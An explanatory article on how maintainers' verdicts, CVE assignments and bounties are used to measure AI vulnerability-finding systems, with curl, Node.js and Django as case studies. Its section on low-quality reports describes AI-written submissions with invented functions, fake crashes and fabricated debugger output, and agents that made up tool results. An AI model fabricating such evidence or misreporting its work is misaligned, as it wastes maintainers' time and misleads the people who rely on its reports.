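# Maintainer verdicts, CVE numbers and bug bounties as tests of AI vulnerability findings

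## How a vulnerability report is judged, and why AI evaluators use the verdict

All software contains mistakes, and some of them let an attacker read, change or disable things the software should protect. Someone who finds such a flaw usually reports it privately to the people who maintain the program, so that users can get a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. AI systems now find and report these flaws in large numbers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, had reported 5,087 of them to 680 open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read and reuse.

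Nobody has a list of the undiscovered flaws in the world's software, so evaluators can't check an AI system's vulnerability reports against one. To show how well a system finds flaws, companies and researchers instead cite decisions by outsiders, such as a project accepting a report, an authority assigning the flaw a CVE number, or a sponsor paying a bounty. People designed the procedures behind these decisions to get software repaired, and evaluators later used them to measure AI systems. How well they work for that depends on the details of each procedure.

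### Bugs, vulnerabilities and reproducers

A project's maintainers decide what goes into the software, what gets fixed and what counts as a security problem. Many do this in their spare time.

A bug is any flaw that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend, and a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone cross a security boundary the software should enforce. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker might read secret data, alter protected data or take down a service. The definition also covers breaches of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" causes much of the difficulty in judging reports, because an outsider may not know the project's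 policy.

Whether a behavior is a vulnerability can depend on who is able to cause it. The Android app for Home Assistant, a home-automation platform, reports the phone's location to a server, which can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent found that the app accepted location messages from any other app on the phone. Nothing crashed, and the recorded location changes all day in normal use. The flaw was a vulnerability because other apps could change that location. It is just as common for a reported behavior not to be a vulnerability because the user already had the necessary access. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other infrastructure projects, gives the example of software that already requires root access, which is full administrative control of the machine. If such software lets its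 user take privileged actions, the user has not crossed a security boundary. Projects record these decisions in a threat model, a statement of which attackers and inputs they defend against and which they do not.

A reproducer is an input or script that triggers the reported fault. Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds generated inputs to open-source programs until one fails. According to Google's *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues*, every issue comes with a file containing the exact bytes given to the program, and a developer can repeat the failure with a single command. A proof-of-concept exploit also shows that an attacker could use the fault.

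### One report, from submission to payment

Larkspur is a fictional open-source library that other programs use to open image files. Each file includes a count of the colours in the picture. An AI agent reading Larkspur's code notices that the library sets aside memory for 256 colours, then copies in as many as the count specifies. The agent builds a small image file with the count set to 300, and Larkspur writes past the end of that memory and crashes.

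So far this is only a candidate, and the company running the agent decides whether to report it. That decision affects every later count. By November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings. In the Larkspur case, a researcher at the company reruns the image, writes down the steps and the affected version, and submits the report through the project's private channel.

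The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), advises maintainers to confirm receipt of a report within one or two days, before anyone has assessed the issue. Readers of published figures can easily mistake this acknowledgement for agreement with the report. Anthropic counts 3,635 findings as "acknowledged by maintainer", which the glossary in its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as a maintainer having responded.

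The report then goes to triage, its first real examination, which determines whether it is real, new and in scope, and how serious it is. CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for such reports, calls this phase "validation and prioritization" in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Two Larkspur maintainers open the image with the current release and reproduce the crash. They search older reports and find no match. One maintainer thinks programs should check images before handing them to Larkspur, but the other points to a page of the documentation that promises safe handling of files from the internet. They settle the disagreement on the basis of that promise and mark the report confirmed.

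OpenSSF offers maintainers four assessments of a report: working as intended, feature request, bug, and vulnerability. Only a vulnerability continues through the security process, while maintainers ask the reporter of a bug to file it again in the ordinary way. If another researcher has already reported the same fault, the verdict is "duplicate", which means the finding is correct but adds no new information. Some reports may stay undecided because the maintainers never reach them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually occupied several of the security team's seven members, and that most reports identified no actual security problem.

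After the flaw is confirmed, the maintainers and the reporter discuss it privately and agree on an embargo, a period in which both sides keep the flaw secret. OpenSSF lists 90 days as the longest usual default. The reporter wants the severity rated HIGH, but the maintainers choose MEDIUM because an attacker must first get somebody to open a file. Not all projects keep flaws of this severity secret; curl now asks reporters to report LOW and MEDIUM issues on its public tracker.

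A maintainer writes a fix that rejects any image with a declared colour count above 256, then reruns the reproducer to check that the crash is gone. The finding's status is now "patched", which is good evidence that the maintainers thought the bug was real, but weaker evidence that they considered it a security problem, because projects also patch ordinary bugs.

The maintainers next draft an advisory, a public notice of what the flaw lets an attacker do, which versions have it, which release fixes it and who found it. They also request a CVE number, a public identifier for one vulnerability in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue; the Home Assistant flaw became CVE-2026-54318. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may issue one, and only within a defined scope. The CNA looks for "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, and under the CVE Program's rules it should normally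 accept the software supplier's determination that one does. Larkspur has to ask an outside CNA, while the curl project is itself a CNA, so the team that confirms a curl report also issues the number. In both cases, the number mostly reflects the maintainers' judgment, with little additional checking.

On release day, Larkspur publishes the repaired version, the advisory and the CVE record together. Any payment usually comes last. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports under published rules, and whoever runs it sets the amount, often by severity. In 2025, a curl reporter could claim a bounty from an outside fund once the project had published the report. Curl's current policy rules out rewards altogether.

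### Why new findings need an outside judge

Evaluators can avoid all this by testing an AI system on flaws that somebody has already found. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark, pairs vulnerable versions of real programs with the original reproducers, crash logs and patches. In the harder of its two settings, the agent receives only the code and a way to build it, and must discover a vulnerability, produce an input that crashes the program and write a repair. The evaluators can then check whether the repair also stops the crash from the original reproducer.

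Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had mostly saturated the company's benchmarks, scoring too near the top for them to be informative. They were also concerned that a model may simply remember a known flaw from its training data. They therefore turned to zero-days, vulnerabilities that nobody knew about, which a model could not have remembered. However, zero-days have no answer key to check the model's findings against.

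OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, which announced a security agent in October 2025, gives both kinds of evidence. The agent identified 92% of the known and deliberately inserted vulnerabilities in test repositories. For ordinary open-source projects, OpenAI could report only that ten of the agent's discoveries had received CVE numbers. When the company relaunched the tool in March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* cited fourteen CVEs. These counts don't show how many reports maintainers rejected or how many flaws the agent missed.

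The trade-off is older than language models. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 14 programs that search source code for faults, lists three properties evaluators want in a set of test cases. The set should be large enough for statistics, be relevant to real software, and have ground truth, the labels that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system's answers. The paper described getting all three together as out of reach. New findings in live projects are relevant and, by now, numerous enough, but their ground truth has to come from somebody's judgment.

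A reproducer helps show that a report is valid, especially for memory errors, because tools such as AddressSanitizer detect when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs found by an earlier Claude model to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real. But running a reproducer shows only that the program misbehaves. Each project decides which misbehaviour counts as a security problem, and curl's maintainers often treat a crash caused by a malicious server as an ordinary bug. A reproducer also can't show whether someone has already reported the bug. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November 2026, partly because many of its reported findings duplicated others of its own. Nor does a reproducer establish how much a flaw matters. Carlini and colleagues describe one that had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years, yet they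 expected it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Some demonstrations don't even test the right program, and CNCF has seen reports in which the reporters copied code out of a project and attacked the copy.

Crash detection also misses flaws like the one in Home Assistant. Zhang and colleagues tried to catch such flaws with 495 automatic checks across 13 Android applications. Most of the checks test a guarantee specific to one application, such as that no other app may change the recorded location. In one of the two attack settings, the researchers also ran generic checks, including ones for crashes and leaked secrets. The generic checks detected none of the 80 successful attacks in that setting, while the application-specific checks detected all of them. Because the application-specific checks test a guarantee rather than look for a particular known flaw, they can score discoveries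 that nobody anticipated.

This is probably the best available substitute for an outside judge, but it still relies on one. The researchers had to work out what each application should guarantee, which took about 30 hours per application. As evidence that they got this right, they cite the maintainers, who had validated 12 of the 23 new vulnerabilities the project found. Six of the 23 had public CVE numbers.

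### Precision and recall

Suppose an evaluator plants 20 vulnerabilities in a program that has no others. An AI system examines it and files 16 reports. Twelve describe planted vulnerabilities, each a different one. The other four describe nothing real and are false positives. The eight vulnerabilities that the system missed are false negatives. Two ratios sum this up:

- Precision is the share of reports that are correct: 12 / 16 = 75%.
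- Recall is the share of existing vulnerabilities that the system found: 12 / 20 = 60%.

A system can improve either precision or recall by sacrificing the other. If it reported every line of the program as suspect, it would have perfect recall but very low precision. Aardvark's 92% is a recall figure, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the system raised.

If the same system files 16 reports of the same quality on a live project, recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the project contains. Precision is still 75%, but the evaluator can't see that. The evaluator sees only that the maintainers confirmed ten reports, rejected four and never answered two. Dividing the confirmed reports by all reports gives an estimated precision of 62.5%, or 71% if the unanswered ones are left out. The maintainers may have confirmed nine real vulnerabilities and one false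 one, rejected three false reports and one correct one, and left two correct reports unanswered.

### How a verdict can mislead

A verdict can be wrong, it can be missing, or it can answer a different question from the one the evaluator is asking.

Verdicts are sometimes wrong, and the procedures allow for this. OpenSSF advises maintainers to explain why they are closing a report as intended behaviour, in case they have misunderstood the report. The CVE Program allows a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to withdraw a published record after determining that no vulnerability exists.

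Missing verdicts can greatly change a measured acceptance rate. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered, not all of them security flaws. Maintainers accepted 37, which is 69.81% of all the reports but 94.87% of the 39 that received a definite verdict. Anyone who quotes the higher figure as the system's precision is assuming that maintainers would have accepted the other 14 at the same rate.

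A mismatch between the question reviewers answered and the one an evaluator is asking is harder to spot, because the published figure may be accurate. By November 2026, outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of Claude's findings and confirmed 6,009, which Anthropic publishes as a true positive rate of 94.2%. The firms were deciding whether each bug was real, so the confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model. If an evaluator counted only new vulnerabilities by the project's own standards, the rate would be the same or lower. Anthropic calls its rate one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches, which stood at 629, more reliable but slow to accumulate.

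Severity ratings have the same weakness. Carlini and colleagues found that expert contractors, hired by the model's maker, gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 sampled reports. The Larkspur maintainers, with their own users in mind, lowered the same flaw's rating from HIGH to MEDIUM. An evaluator who counts only serious findings would have to choose whose rating to believe.

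## How maintainers separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs

A maintainer who opens a vulnerability report has to decide whether the fault actually occurs, whether an attacker can cause it, and whether the project promises to defend against that attacker. The maintainer also has to judge whether any real user would have the software set up in the way the attack requires and, if so, how much harm would follow. A report can fail on any of these points, and an evaluator who counts only confirmations can't tell which.

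An AI system's score can depend heavily on which question is asked. In November 2026, curl's maintainers graded 45 vulnerabilities that an Anthropic service had reported. The results in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) support a success rate of either 91% or 11%, depending on the question.

The curl, Node.js and Django projects explain in detail what they will and won't accept. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, often on servers, and Django is a toolkit for building websites in Python.

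### From a fault to a vulnerability

A reproducer usually shows whether the fault occurs, but projects limit which reproducers they accept. Django requires one that runs on supported versions of Python and contains code that could plausibly exist in a real website. An AI agent might call one of Django's private internal functions directly, with arguments no website would pass, and get a real failure that the security team won't accept. curl treats only released versions as secure, so a flaw in code still under development doesn't count as a vulnerability. Its maintainers also close reports of LOW or MEDIUM flaws that affect only releases more than three years old.

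The attacker also needs a way to get harmful input to the faulty code. Under its policy, Django's security team won't consider attacks that need request headers or web addresses longer than 8K bytes, because the servers that normally stand in front of Django block them. The policy sets similar limits of 2.5 MB for the body of a request and 100 KB for text that passes through Django's page templates. A function that hangs on a 3 MB request body has a real fault, but Django's default settings already stop anyone from exploiting it.

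Many verdicts depend on the threat model, which includes what the maintainers trust. In Node.js' *Security*, the maintainers don't trust data that arrives over a network connection or the contents of files that a program opens. They do trust the operating system, the application's own code, any packages its developer installed, and the values that code passes to Node.js functions. If a malformed network message crashes the part of Node.js that reads web requests, that is a vulnerability. If a website passes a visitor's filename unchecked to a Node.js function that builds file paths, and the visitor uses this to read a secret file, the maintainers would call that a flaw in the website. A later version of *Security* makes application developers responsible for checking such input.

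Sometimes the verdict depends on what the documentation says. Node.js's maintainers count outside control of a configuration file as a vulnerability if Node.js loads the file automatically and changing it can expose protected data, but not if the documentation mentions the file. They may fix such a flaw by updating the documentation. curl's maintainers make a similar distinction, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, on 11 April that several recent good-quality reports had turned out to concern unclear documentation.

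Projects that do similar work can disagree about whether the same type of flaw is a vulnerability. Each line of a web request ends with two invisible characters, a carriage return and a line feed, and someone who inserts them into a field can sometimes add extra lines. curl's maintainers don't treat this "CRLF injection" as a security problem, because they consider users free to send unusual bytes. But the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js and related projects, published a CVE in early 2026 for CRLF injection in undici, a program that makes web requests from Node.js, and rated it moderate. Node.js's maintainers also generally treat an unrecoverable crash caused by data from a remote server as a vulnerability, while curl's maintainers usually don't. An AI system could therefore find the same type of flaw in two programs and have one project confirm it and the other reject it.

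Whether any real user would meet the conditions is harder to write down as a rule. According to Stenberg, AI models now often report strange combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use. They also report failures that happen every time, which a developer would notice at once. Three flaws that curl fixed in June 2026 show how fine the distinction can be. All of them involved stray dots at the end of a hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the server:

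- With one dot after a numerical address, curl mistook the number for a name and applied a looser check to the server's certificate.
- With two dots after a name, curl misread its own record of which sites require encryption.
- With one dot after a name such as example.co.uk, a site could set a cookie that curl would also send to other sites ending in co.uk.

Only the cookie flaw became a CVE. Stenberg doesn't explain why, but it is possibly because a website could exploit that flaw by itself. The other flaw required a name with two trailing dots, which the domain name system forbids, so someone would first have had to set one up by other means.

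Maintainers then assign a severity to each flaw that passes all these tests. curl's security team uses four levels and refuses to use CVSS, a common formula that produces a score from 0 to 10. A LOW flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger. A MEDIUM flaw is easier to trigger, but usually needs something else to go wrong before it becomes serious. A HIGH flaw does serious damage and isn't hard to exploit, and a CRITICAL one lets a remote attacker easily take over a common type of system without any action by the user. Django's team starts from the type of attack. For example, it rates running code on the server as High and denial of service (making a service unavailable) as Low, although it may adjust either rating. A total of "high-severity findings" across projects therefore combines flaws rated by different criteria.

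### Threat models as grading rules

Security policies decide so many verdicts that they act as a marking scheme for an AI system's reports. Node.js's team uses a language model to help with the marking. According to a mid-2026 update from the OpenJS Foundation (2026), the model compares each report that the team queues for a security release with the threat model, earlier CVEs and past reports, then returns a confidence score and an estimated CVSS score. The rules for Node.js reports on HackerOne, the platform that receives them, still give the project's maintainers the final word on what is a vulnerability.

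An AI company can also compare its model's findings with the project's policy before submitting them. Two companies with equally capable models might get quite different confirmation rates because only one gave its model the policy. This matters if the evaluator wants to know how well a model finds faults in code, but less if the aim is to judge how useful the whole service is to maintainers, since a good human researcher would also read the policy first.

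Django's team asks reporters to leave out severity scores and any judgment about whether the issue is a vulnerability, because long analysis slows triage. A confirmation from Django is therefore good evidence that an AI system found a real security flaw, but it doesn't show that the system could have told the flaw apart from an ordinary bug. The scan of curl did test whether an AI system could make that distinction.

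### Forty-five findings in curl

curl's maintainers had asked for the scan. At the end of October 2026, one of them enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source programs for security problems. An automated email arrived on 5 November with 68 findings. The scanner had already sorted them into 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs, and had rated one of the vulnerabilities MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW. Each of the 45 came with a written report and a reproducer, and many also had a suggested fix.

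Stenberg filed the 45 as separate public issues over several days. According to his *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), each issue carries an "assess" label until the maintainers replace it with a severity or with NONE, and anyone may comment or object.

The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities and rated them all LOW, including the one the scanner had rated MEDIUM. They judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report recommended replacing curl's correct method with one that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

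| Question about the 45 findings | Findings that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Does it describe a real problem? | 41 | 91% |
| Is it a vulnerability? | 5 | 11% |
| Is it a vulnerability of the severity the scanner gave? | 4 | 9% |
| Is it a vulnerability rated MEDIUM or higher? | 0 | 0% |

The 91% shows that the scanner rarely reported problems that did not exist. It is close to the 94.2% true positive rate that Anthropic publishes for Claude's findings in general. The 11% shows how often curl's maintainers agreed that what the scanner called a vulnerability was one. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

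The low figure is hard to interpret because curl's maintainers use the NONE label both for issues with no security risk and for issues whose risk is too small to count as LOW. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs may pose no security risk, in which case the scanner was wrong to call them vulnerabilities. For others, the scanner may have correctly described an attack that the maintainers considered too far-fetched to matter. The totals don't show how many bugs fall into each group.

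The results Stenberg published also don't show whether the scanner mistook any vulnerabilities for ordinary bugs, because the maintainers hadn't yet analysed the 23 findings it had classed as ordinary bugs. If a few of those turn out to be vulnerabilities, the scanner was unreliable both when it classed findings as vulnerabilities and when it classed them as ordinary bugs.

Stenberg also reported that maintainers called 80% of the scanner's findings in this batch "just a bug", compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year. A weakness in the scanner probably explains part of the difference. But he added that the project had higher requirements by November, so some of the earlier reports might not have qualified as vulnerabilities under the later standard.

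### "Lower than LOW"

curl's maintainers used to aim for completeness. In Stenberg's *NVD damage continued* (2023), he described a policy of registering a CVE for every problem that could have a security impact, including many LOW and MEDIUM ones.

By 2026 the team also had an informal category it calls "lower than LOW". Stenberg explained in *a CVE dispute* that these flaws carry a tiny risk in principle, but their requirements are so extreme and convoluted that practically no user would ever meet them. The team fixes these bugs without issuing CVE numbers. One of them required a hostname that began with a dot, and its reporter formally disputed the team's refusal to issue a CVE number.

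Stenberg's main argument is that a CVE creates work for everybody else. He estimates that libcurl, the library that other programs use to transfer data, runs in around thirty billion installations. When curl publishes a CVE, security teams have to find out whether it affects them, and many then update their software. Curl does little of this work itself, so he thinks its maintainers have a duty to consider it, since the work protects nobody if the flaw will never hurt anyone.

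The argument is a reasonable basis for not publishing a CVE, but it concerns the value of an announcement rather than the accuracy of a report. An evaluator who records a lower-than-LOW verdict as a false positive is treating a decision that an announcement isn't worthwhile as evidence that the AI system made a mistake.

In November 2026, Stenberg wrote that the curl team had decided to gradually raise the requirements for a LOW rating, and that it now sets more issues to NONE when they seem "too ridiculous or unlikely". The team had discussed dismissing every LOW issue but decided it couldn't, because the CVE Program allows appeals and someone else could issue a CVE number for a true vulnerability that curl had ignored.

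Some of the change is visible in curl's written policy, which in April 2025 listed 14 kinds of issue that its maintainers don't consider vulnerabilities. By November 2026 the list had grown to 19, with new entries for test code, weak algorithms that users explicitly ask for, CRLF injection, unreleased code and old releases. A few of these may only record existing practice. The severity policy had also changed, so problems that basic testing would probably reveal are now unlikely to be rated above LOW. The maintainers reason that users who don't test can't expect a secure setup.

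Individual verdicts can change within a day or so, without any change of policy. On Friday 17 April 2026, Stenberg confirmed what would have been the seventh vulnerability waiting for curl's next release, then withdrew the confirmation and called it "just a bug". The queue was back to six by the time Stenberg (2026) sent his weekly email on Saturday. He has led the project for decades, and if he can reasonably go either way on a report, a single verdict is weak evidence that an AI system misclassified a bug.

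### The case against a higher bar

The strongest objection to "lower than LOW" is that maintainers have to predict that practically no user will meet the flaw's conditions. Stenberg himself wrote in the same post that curl's maintainers don't know how people use the software and so can't take that into account when they rate a flaw. With thirty billion installations, many inside other companies' products, even a very strange configuration may exist somewhere.

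The maintainers can judge some things without seeing how people use the software. They know which hostnames the internet's naming system forbids, and they can tell when a combination of options would always fail. Their judgment is more convincing in these cases than when they guess which features people combine.

A dispute over Node.js shows that whether a bug counts as a vulnerability can depend on how the software is used. When a function calls itself too many times, Node.js normally produces an error that the program can catch and recover from. With a feature called async_hooks switched on, Node.js could instead shut down immediately. *Mitigating Denial-of-Service Vulnerability from Unrecoverable Stack Space Exhaustion* (Collina and Cheung, 2026) explained that many websites used this feature without their developers having chosen it, because the popular frameworks React and Next.js and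 most performance-monitoring tools relied on it. A visitor to an affected site could crash the whole server by sending data nested thousands of levels deep.

The React and Next.js teams reported the problem in December 2025. Cheung replied that Node.js couldn't treat it as a vulnerability. The JavaScript language standard doesn't guarantee a recoverable error in this situation, so applications shouldn't have depended on one. The Node.js team still put the fix in its January 2026 security release because so many applications were at risk. The announcement, as quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), gave the flaw a CVE number and a Medium rating. An evaluator who relied on the CVE record would therefore count the finding as a success, while one who relied on Cheung's verdict would count it as a failure.

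The people who reported this flaw build software on top of Node.js and could show how common the conditions were. An AI agent with only Node.js's source code might have found the same flaw without being able to show this.

Overload gives maintainers another reason to decline reports. If they set an issue to NONE, they still have to fix the bug, but they don't have to write an advisory, work out which versions it affects or publish a CVE record. Stenberg has openly linked the two, describing maintainers as close to the limit of what they could manage and saying that he personally aims to turn down more claimed vulnerabilities when they don't hurt any real users or applications. A tired team could still reach the right verdict on every one of these, but it has an incentive to decline them.

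Reporters have the opposite incentive. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem, and a company that sells or promotes an AI system also gains from a longer list of vulnerabilities. curl's move to public handling provides some check on both sides, since outsiders can read the reports and ask for a reassessment, but only if people who know curl well enough take the time to do so.

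### Comparing models tested months apart

Suppose an evaluator submits 40 reports from one model in spring, and the maintainers confirm eight, or 20%. In autumn, a better model produces another 40, of which 12 would have met the spring standard. By then the maintainers have adopted a stricter standard, and they confirm only six of those 12. That is 15% of the 40 reports, so the better model appears to be worse.

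curl's own results show how difficult the real comparisons are. In May 2026, the project received a scan made with Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the security team agreed with one, which it rated LOW, called another an ordinary bug, and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. By the share of claimed vulnerabilities that curl confirmed, the May scan beat the November one, 20% to 11%. By the share that described a real problem, it lost badly, 40% to 91%.

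These results are very weak evidence about which model is better. One different verdict in May would have changed either of that scan's figures by 20 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model OSS Scanner uses, and the two scans may have had different thresholds for calling something a vulnerability. The code had also changed. Stenberg estimated in May that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and said that new bugs were getting harder to find. The difficulty of finding new bugs and the higher bar would both tend to lower a later model's confirmation rate.

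Between the two scans, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 12 June that the review had produced 22 issues, one of which the curl project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. That is about 5%, a lower share than in May or November, but the 22 may have included issues that nobody had claimed were vulnerabilities.

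Node.js's standard has changed too. In July 2025, its maintainers counted as a vulnerability anything that untrusted data could do to make Node.js unavailable, with few further conditions. They later required reports of memory leaks, in which a program gradually uses up memory, to meet ten conditions, and have since extended these conditions to every denial-of-service report. For example, the attack must work quickly and use far fewer of the attacker's resources than of the server's. The maintainers also now require any JavaScript behaviour involved to be well defined in the language standard, which would probably exclude the async_hooks flaw. A model that specialises in finding crashes would score lower under these rules than in 2025 for the same reports.

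Going further back is harder still, because curl's team used its four severity levels before anyone had properly documented them. Stenberg (2022) posted the first draft of the definitions, *Severity levels*, in December 2022.

An evaluator can avoid much of this by having the same maintainers grade both models' reports at the same time, without telling them which model wrote which. If one set is old, the evaluator can ask for a fresh verdict under the current rules, using the version of the code that the model searched. curl makes this possible in principle, because it publishes every vulnerability report it has handled, valid or not. But the maintainers would have to spend more time on old reports when they are already struggling with new ones.

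## Low-quality AI reports and how projects responded

In November 2026, an Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl, and 41 of them were real problems. Eighteen months earlier, curl's maintainers were getting AI-written reports with nothing true in them. They used the term "AI slop" for reports that look competent but are false or worthless. During 2025, curl's confirmation rate, the share of submitted reports that the project confirms as vulnerabilities, fell to a third or less of its earlier level. The rate had recovered by April 2026, but it is hard to say why, because in the meantime the project had stopped paying for reports and changed platforms twice, and AI models had kept improving.

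### A report with nothing real in it

In May 2025 someone reported an exploit in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts Stenberg's description of the report at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. The reporter named an affected release, curl 8.13.0, and supplied a proof of concept, instructions for setting up a test environment, and output from GDB, a tool for inspecting programs when they crash. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake. Stenberg said he was still inexperienced with such reports and wasted far too much time on this one.

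Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, examines an example with the same faults and concludes that "nothing in this report is real." The function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session was invented, including the values it showed in the processor's registers.

These details used to be good evidence. Someone who had really crashed curl could copy them from a debugger session, which would show the function where the crash occurred. The register values might also show whether an attacker could control what happened next. Faking these details convincingly took skill, and few people with that skill had a reason to do it, but a language model can write them without running curl.

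In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how language models generate text. A model that lacks a fact it needs may produce statistically plausible text instead of checking. They cite earlier research in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code, apparently because the prompt was worded as if the code contained one. They also describe AI agents that ran a real tool and then misread or made up its output. This account fits the reports of 2025 better than those of late 2026, which often came with working reproducers.

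### Cheap to write, expensive to refute

Asking a chatbot to find a security flaw in curl takes seconds. To refute the answer, a maintainer might first search the code for the function it names. If the function isn't there, the answer could still be right, because the function could belong to another version or to one of the separate libraries that curl relies on. The maintainer then has to build the right version, set up a server and run the proof of concept. One run can prove that a crash is real, but if nothing crashes, the reporter can still blame a different compiler or operating system.

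Asking the reporter for details can make things worse. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that reporters often replied with an apology followed by more AI-written text, so maintainers ended up talking to a bot through a human.

Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for curl. He counted eight time-wasting reports in the week before he wrote, which would have taken the team 12 to 96 hours.

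In his October slides, Stenberg quotes a larger example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

Accurate reports are expensive too. Stenberg says that better reports take longer to assess, and the true ones also need fixing.

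### curl's confirmation rate from 2024 to 2026

Before the surge in AI reports, about one in six reports to curl described a real vulnerability. In 2025, as of early July, about 5% did, and Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions as AI slop. At FOSDEM, around the end of January 2026, he put the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities at one in 20 or 30, or roughly 3% to 5%.

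The reports Stenberg labelled as AI slop can't explain most of this fall. If 20 of every 100 reports were slop and 5 were real vulnerabilities, removing the slop would raise the share of real ones only from 5% to about 6%. He said "human slop" had increased as well, although he suspected AI had written some of it. The 5% figure is rough, because at about two reports a week, curl would have received only about 50 by early July, including two or three real vulnerabilities.

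At the end of January 2026, curl closed its bug bounty. The programme began in 2019 and had paid over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities by July 2025. The project also moved its vulnerability reports from HackerOne to GitHub. On 4 February, Stenberg said that early data suggested ending payments might not make much difference. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) then wrote that the flood of reports had "dried out substantially", and wondered whether the move to GitHub was partly responsible.

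curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments. One of Stenberg's complaints about GitHub matters to anyone who wants to calculate a confirmation rate: it gave the team no way to publish rejected reports or to label them as slop for later statistics. An outsider would have seen only the successes.

After the return, reports arrived faster than ever, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* on 22 April that the confirmation rate was back to 15% or 16%, slightly above its 2024 level. Far more of the remaining reports identified an ordinary bug than before. About a month later, Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was getting more than one report a day, double the pace of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

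These figures allow a rough comparison of how many real vulnerabilities people reported in each period. The table sets the number of reports in 2024 to 100 and extrapolates the spring 2026 pace to a whole year.

| Period | Reports | Confirmation rate | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15% | about 15 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | 3–5% | 6–13 |
| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 |

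The confirmation rate was almost the same in spring 2026 as in 2024, although people were reporting at least four times as many real vulnerabilities. The rate fell in 2025 mostly because of extra bad reports. Even if the number of real vulnerabilities had stayed at 15, the larger number of reports would have cut the rate to between 6% and 7.5%.

The maintainers took July off and accepted no vulnerability reports. In October, Stenberg described the situation as "High quality in large volumes". By November, he had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the paid programme had produced between 2019 and July 2025, though the 2026 total may include flaws that the project found with its own tools. He also said that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

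Since 26 October, curl has handled LOW and MEDIUM reports in public to share the work among more people. Stenberg says the team could quickly place over 90% of submissions from recent years below HIGH, so the change affects nearly all reports. If a reporter sends a LOW or MEDIUM vulnerability to HackerOne anyway, the team closes it as "informative" and asks the reporter to refile it on GitHub. An evaluator who used only HackerOne outcomes would therefore count real vulnerabilities as failures.

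Stenberg has said only that the average confirmation rate for all of 2026 was above the November scan's 11%. The maintainers judged that scan by their stricter standard for a LOW rating.

### Other projects and programmes

Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had seen the same change. People from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Django, said they had. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer. Still, the projects differ greatly in size and purpose, so a cause specific to curl is less likely.

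More accurate reports also caused problems. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, had also seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he argues that keeping such a flaw secret until it is fixed no longer makes much sense, because someone else could publish it the next day.

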